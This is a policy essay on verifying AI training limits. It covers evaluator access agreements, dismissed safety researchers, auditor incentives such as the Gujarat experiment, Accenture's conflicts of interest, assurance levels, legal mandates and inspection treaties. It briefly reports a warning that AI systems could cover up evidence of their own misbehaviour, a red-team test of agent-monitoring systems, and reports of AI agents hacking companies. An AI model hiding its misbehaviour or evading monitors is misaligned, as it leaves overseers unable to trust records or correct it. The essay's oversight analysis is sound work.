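OpenAI agreed more detailed terms on 16 November with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

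Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo about a forbidden training run whose logs somebody had deleted. If OpenAI declined to attest to the engineer's account, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said. Under a training limit, inspectors would need a separate, confidential way to report such claims to whoever enforces the agreement.

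The blogger welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

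Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied doing.

OpenAI rejects these explanations and says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It is unclear from the public statements who is right.

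Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to reviewers, as the three warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. If OpenAI's account is correct, the case also shows that cooperating with reviewers can easily lead to a dispute over what an employee was allowed to share. Written rules on what employees may share would help both sides, since Korbak says he received no details of what he had done wrong. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the November agreement shows that OpenAI had not ended the relationship.

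### How much a small team can read

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. After Anthropic's announcement, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

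Reading the earlier sample of 3,000 jobs would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes a job. With a 40-hour week, METR's two and a half people had about 1,100 hours during their eleven weeks at Anthropic, so reading the sample would have taken nearly all their time. The two researchers at OpenAI had about 240 hours, enough to read 720 jobs. They would have had a 51% chance of finding at least one forbidden job if one job in 1,000 broke a rule and they recognised every violation they read.

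Six reviewers could finish the full sample in just over four weeks. Krell's claim is therefore too strong for a narrow task such as sampling job logs, if the reviewers do little else. It is more convincing for METR's actual task, which includes assessing Anthropic's models, safety practices and incidents.

### Reviewing risk and detecting concealment

Every review described here depended on a company's consent, and the reviewers admit that this affected their work. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, although they stood by their findings. They also said they made some judgement calls with the worry that they might deter developers from inviting reviewers after serious incidents. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

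Risk reviewers also have a different task from inspectors. They judge whether the evidence supports a company's argument that its models are safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that reviewers can clearly confirm or refute.

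A compute limit avoids much of this problem because a company either stayed under a stated number of operations or did not. However, inspectors would also need complete records. In its May review, METR could judge Anthropic's February risk report inadequate by examining the argument and supporting material, but this would not have revealed a secret cluster if every document METR received omitted it.

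Even an honest company may have incomplete records. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. If inspectors discovered that a log was missing, they would have to work out whether a person, a software fault or an AI agent was responsible.

None of these exercises measured how often reviewers would find a training run that a company had deliberately hidden. In March, Anthropic allowed a related kind of test, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A test of document inspection could reverse these roles. A few employees would hide a harmless training run, and the reviewers would try to find it in the company's records.

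## Who would be trusted to inspect and to enforce a release ban

So far, AI companies have chosen their own reviewers. METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research all reviewed companies by invitation, on terms agreed with those companies. Under a training limit, a developer's competitors would also have to believe the findings, and someone would need the authority to keep an unlisted model off the market.

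A candidate for this work has to pass five tests:

1. Independence: the inspector gains nothing from a clean report and loses nothing by an unfavourable one.
2. Competence: the inspector can tell permitted work from forbidden work.
3. Access: the inspector can open records and rooms of its own choosing, as well as those the developer offers.
4. Secrecy: competitors, hackers and foreign governments do not learn what the inspector learns.
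5. Power: a report of a breach has consequences for the developer.

The entries below are judgements about how six candidates would probably do, since nobody has yet inspected a developer for compliance with a training limit.

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Access | Secrecy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Weak: the company can dismiss them | Strong on the company's own systems | Widest | Strong | Only through managers and the board |
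| Paid audit firms | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Strong on records, weaker on AI training | Set by contract | Good, if they keep clients apart | None of their own |
| Non-profit evaluators | Stronger on money, but they need invitations | Strong, in small teams | By consent | Little tested | Publicity |
| Government institutes | Independent of companies, but not of ministers | Strong, with few staff | By consent, unless a law compels it | Good, with security-cleared staff | Through a regulator or court |
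| International authority | Depends on its members | It would have to recruit experts | Set by treaty | Harder with staff from many countries | Mostly through its members |
| Inspectors from a rival state | Independent of the host, with motives of their own | Strong | Set by treaty | Weakest | Retaliation or leaving the agreement |

Some of these tests conflict. Internal auditors are employees, so they can see the most, but the company can also dismiss them. A rival state's inspectors would search hardest for a breach, but they would also gain the most from stealing what they read. The parties might therefore have internal auditors reconcile the chip-hours every month and outside inspectors repeat part of that work on a sample they pick themselves.

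The skills inspectors need depend on the rule they are checking. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that it is hard to learn much from a model's test results about how it will behave in other settings. Counting chip-hours is easier, and accountants and data-centre engineers could do most of it. A ban on certain kinds of research would need inspectors who can read training code, and many people with that skill work for the developers or used to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period for anyone who moves between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. That would protect independence but leave too few inspectors at first.

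### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to try another arrangement at 473 plants over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

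They picked about half of the plants at random for the new arrangement and left the others as they were. At the chosen plants, four things changed:

- Chance decided which auditor each plant got.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold it.
- Other technicians returned to a random fifth of the auditors' measurements and repeated them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

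Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors therefore passed 93 of every 100 plants, and at least 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A plant that passed still had at least a 56% chance or so of being over the limit, compared with 59% for all plants, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a clean report.

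Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. As a rough illustration, if the same reduction applied to those 52 false passes, a clean report would lower the chance of a breach from 59% to about 20%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than individual auditors' honesty.

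The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. On a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. The effect on pollution was much smaller than the effect on honesty. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

### Applying it to AI developers

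Repeat checks would carry over most easily, because a second team can reread a preserved job log. If inspectors examined 3,000 jobs, a second team could recheck 600 of them at random. If the first team had wrongly passed one job in every 100, the sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the mistakes, though the second team would still have to recognise it.

Random assignment would work less well for AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes outside evaluators as a handful of small groups. If there were only four evaluators, a developer could prepare for all of them. Frequent rotation would also waste time, because each new team would have to learn the company's systems. An agreement could assign evaluators by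 lot every two or three years and have a different organisation do the repeat checks.

Central payment needs a body that collects the money and sets the fees. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund. If the companies controlled the fund, they could still withhold money from an evaluator that criticized them, so the contributions and fees would have to be fixed in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works similarly. By law it recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the businesses it licenses, and a plant owner cannot cut its payments in response to a strict inspection.

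Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish plants. Without such a regulator, honest auditors might have had less effect on emissions. Better incentives for auditors would not have helped with a factory the regulator did not know about, and they would not help inspectors find an undeclared data centre.

### Accenture's appointment at Anthropic

Anthropic chose and pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes attacking models to expose flaws and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

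Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic criticised this kind of funding in the same announcement. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

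The two companies already did extensive business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Anthropic's coding tool. The companies also planned to develop products for banks, hospitals and governments, and to invest together in a centre for designing new products.

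On the day of Accenture's appointment, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on evaluators' independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, which are that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies. Accenture fails the last condition on any ordinary reading. A direct fee is compatible with the letter if it does not vary with the results.

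Anthropic's own criteria are looser. It wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. An extra $1 billion spread over five years, or $200 million a year, would be about 0.3% of that, so the group as a whole hardly depends on Anthropic. But the managers who sell Claude to Accenture's clients depend on it much more, and a damaging report from Faculty would make their product harder to sell.

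Accenture also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It plans to evaluate other AI developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several clients makes Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but it would then hold the secrets of several rivals while selling products from all of them.

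Verifying limits at several developers would take many more people than non-profit evaluators have today, but a large consulting company can recruit and train them quickly. A rule from financial auditing could reduce the conflict of interest that arises if the company also does business with a developer it inspects. Since 2002, American law has forbidden accountants to sell many consulting services to a listed company while they audit its accounts. Under a similar rule, Accenture could inspect Anthropic or help it sell Claude, but not both.

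### Non-profits depend on access

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. AFP reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. An agreement could require evaluators to disclose such ties, and could pair METR with a team that has different connections.

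A company can also pressure an evaluator it doesn't pay. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that companies could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). An evaluator that loses access cannot do its work, and a competitor may replace it. A legal right of entry would remove much of this pressure.

### Four levels of assurance

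To show how thoroughly an auditor has checked, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. They recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Level 2 auditors would see more non-public information, accept fewer of the company's statements on trust, and assess risks across the whole organisation. Level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them feasible.

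Training a forbidden model on a hidden cluster is this kind of deception. Companies or countries that distrust each other would therefore want a level 4 audit, which nobody can currently provide. An audit at level 1 or 2 could still find honest mistakes and confirm that the declared figures add up. Auditors might reach high confidence sooner on a narrow claim about the compute used on declared chips, because the levels apply to much broader audits of safety and security.

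The paper also recommends that audit findings come with conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, inspectors might confirm that a developer's use of its 100,000 declared chips complied with the limits in March. If the developer opened another building in April, it could no longer cite the March finding as proof of compliance.

Auditors would need supervision as well. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to inspect accounting firms. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. The paper's many contributors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain work if auditing expanded,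 but this supervision would also restrict them.

### Who has a mandate now

Existing laws give several bodies some power over AI developers, but none was written to verify a general limit on training.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This reporting is useful for verification because it covers models that customers cannot see, but SB 53 does not require an outside audit. AB 1405, a California bill introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors, which could help in choosing inspectors but would not give them access to developers' premises. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, too late for auditors there to check a pause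 made in 2026.

The lawmakers behind these state measures have mainly worried about how models behave. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026) cites reports of AI agents hacking companies and calls them a "warning shot". An auditor who checks safeguards against such behaviour may not need to count a company's chips.

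The EU comes closest to requiring a declaration of a training run. Its AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or after the provider knows that it will. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. But the duties apply to models meant for the EU market, so a developer that trained a model purely for its own research might not have to notify anyone.

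In the United States, the main national commitment is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. NPR reported that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is one page long and has no terms for how the reviews should work, according to Reuters. It is voluntary, so a company that broke the pledge would damage its reputation but face no penalty under the accord. CNBC reported that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing".

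Congress could create a firmer mandate. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The article argues that this would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers and auditors into it. Such a market could supply trained inspectors for a training limit, though the law would have to direct them to check compliance with the limit instead of judging whether risks are acceptable.

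Government institutes have expertise but little legal power. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, have tested models mainly through voluntary arrangements with developers. The UK institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025. Congress gave its US counterpart up to $10 million in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. If an inspector cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and support, $10 million would pay for 25 people. Placing six at each of five developers would take 30, and checking data centres and looking for undeclared ones would take more.

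### Separating the finding from the order

The body that finds the facts should be separate from the one that blocks a release. In American air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot ground an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration makes that decision. This separation lets investigators report what they found without having to defend the consequences of acting on it.

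For AI, inspection and enforcement also need different standards of proof. Suppose inspectors think it 60% likely that a new model came from a forbidden run. That could be enough to delay the model's release for two weeks while they examine more records, but not enough to justify a heavy fine. If the same officials judged the evidence and set the penalty, they might soften a finding to avoid a penalty they thought excessive. Inspectors should state how strong the evidence is, and the enforcing body should decide what action it justifies.

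Enforcing a release ban requires less access than inspecting training. The enforcing body needs the list of permitted models, a way to receive complaints, and the legal power to order a withdrawal. It would seldom have to read a developer's code or messages. This makes a government regulator easier to accept, since companies would not have to show it many secrets. Exceptions are harder to handle, because the regulator would need technical advice to decide whether a safety patch also improved the model. It could get that advice from the inspectors.

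A government might also abuse the power by approving a favoured company's patches within a day and making a rival wait a month. Published reasons, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would make this harder. Without published reasons, Anthropic could not easily have contested the American order against Claude Fable 5.

A drawback of separating inspection from enforcement is that the enforcing body may do nothing. The IAEA can report a country that breaks its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China are permanent members of the Council and can veto its resolutions, so if an AI agreement used the same route, neither could expect the Council to punish the other. The practical penalty for a breach would be that the other side resumed training, so each government would need access to the evidence in time to decide whether to resume.

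### Espionage and the argument that secrets already leak

Companies already worry that embedded reviewers might carry secrets to competitors. Governments have more reason to worry, since a rival state's inspectors might work for its intelligence services. The case for whole-lab inspection in AI Frontiers, described earlier, is that much of what inspectors would see already gets out through staff, spies and hackers.

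The strength of that reply depends on the secret. Let *b* be the chance that an inspection leaks it, *a* the chance that the rival would get it anyway, and *V* what its owner loses if the rival gets it. If the two chances are independent, inspection adds an expected loss of

*b* × (1 − *a*) × *V*.

Suppose *b* is 50%. Inspecting a training method that has an 80% chance of leaking anyway then adds an expected loss of 10% of its value. For military requests to an AI system, which have only a 10% chance of leaking otherwise, the added expected loss is 45%. AI Frontiers' argument is therefore strongest for research ideas that employees take with them when they change jobs, and much weaker for military data, customers' records and the weights of unreleased models. Inspectors can often use fingerprints instead of the weights themselves.

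The loss would also be uneven. American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, so they probably have more methods to lose. China might care more about revealing where its data centres are and how it obtained its chips. Equal numbers of inspectors would not make the exchange equal, so negotiators might have to restrict access to different records in each country.

### Spying under cover of the Iraq inspections

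The UN inspections in Iraq show how intelligence services can misuse inspections. The inspection body, UNSCOM, borrowed staff and equipment, including an American spy plane, from governments that also gave it intelligence about what Iraq was hiding. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying.

In March 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Inspections had already ended. Iraq had stopped cooperating, and the inspectors had left shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country in December 1998. But the report damaged UNSCOM's reputation, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a body that employed its inspectors as UN staff. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors had been on loan from their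 governments. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

Inspectors at AI companies could gather information of similar military value. Logs and floor plans would show where a country's largest data centres are and how they get their power, and a foreign intelligence service could use staff lists to decide whom to recruit. An agreement could require raw records to stay in the host country and allow inspectors to take out only their findings. Both sides would also have to examine any device that inspectors installed, because the American equipment in Iraq was hidden inside a system that Iraq had accepted.

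An international authority would not remove this risk, because few people know how to inspect a large training run and most of them live in the countries that the agreement would restrain. The authority could reduce the risk by paying inspectors itself, searching them when they leave a site and letting the host reject individuals. The IAEA already lets states object to particular inspectors. But if a host could reject people without limit, it could turn away everyone competent.

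### Resident inspectors and the missile treaty

Resident inspectors have worked for decades where they had legal backing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant, normally to seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. The commission can also order a plant to close. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a week after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. It acted on a tip, even though it had inspectors stationed at the plant. AI inspectors would likewise need to be on site, receive confidential reports from staff and have legal authority.

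The American inspectors at Votkinsk worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which also let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for American Pershing missiles. Each government knew that if it obstructed inspectors, the other could do the same. Each country gave the other a list of its inspectors in advance, and the other could object to names on specified grounds. Most missiles left Votkinsk in closed canisters, and the inspectors could have only a few opened each year, at times they chose.

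An AI agreement could use a similar quota. Each side might have the right to open 300 randomly chosen chip-hours of work every quarter. In the earlier example, that number gave a 95% chance of finding a run that used 1% of the logged total. The host would expose only those jobs, in a room on its own premises, but could not know beforehand which ones. Inspectors could not browse through messages and follow up on hints, so a quota suits a limit on compute better than a ban on kinds of research.

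Although missiles are easier to inspect than training, the treaty shows that two hostile governments can tolerate each other's inspectors for more than a decade when access is mutual and narrow. The United States and China could negotiate such terms in the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026, which has a further exchange due by November, but the dialogue itself gives neither country a right to inspect. As a first step on verification, each country could host the hidden-run test suggested earlier at one declared data centre, with the other country's inspectors doing the searching.
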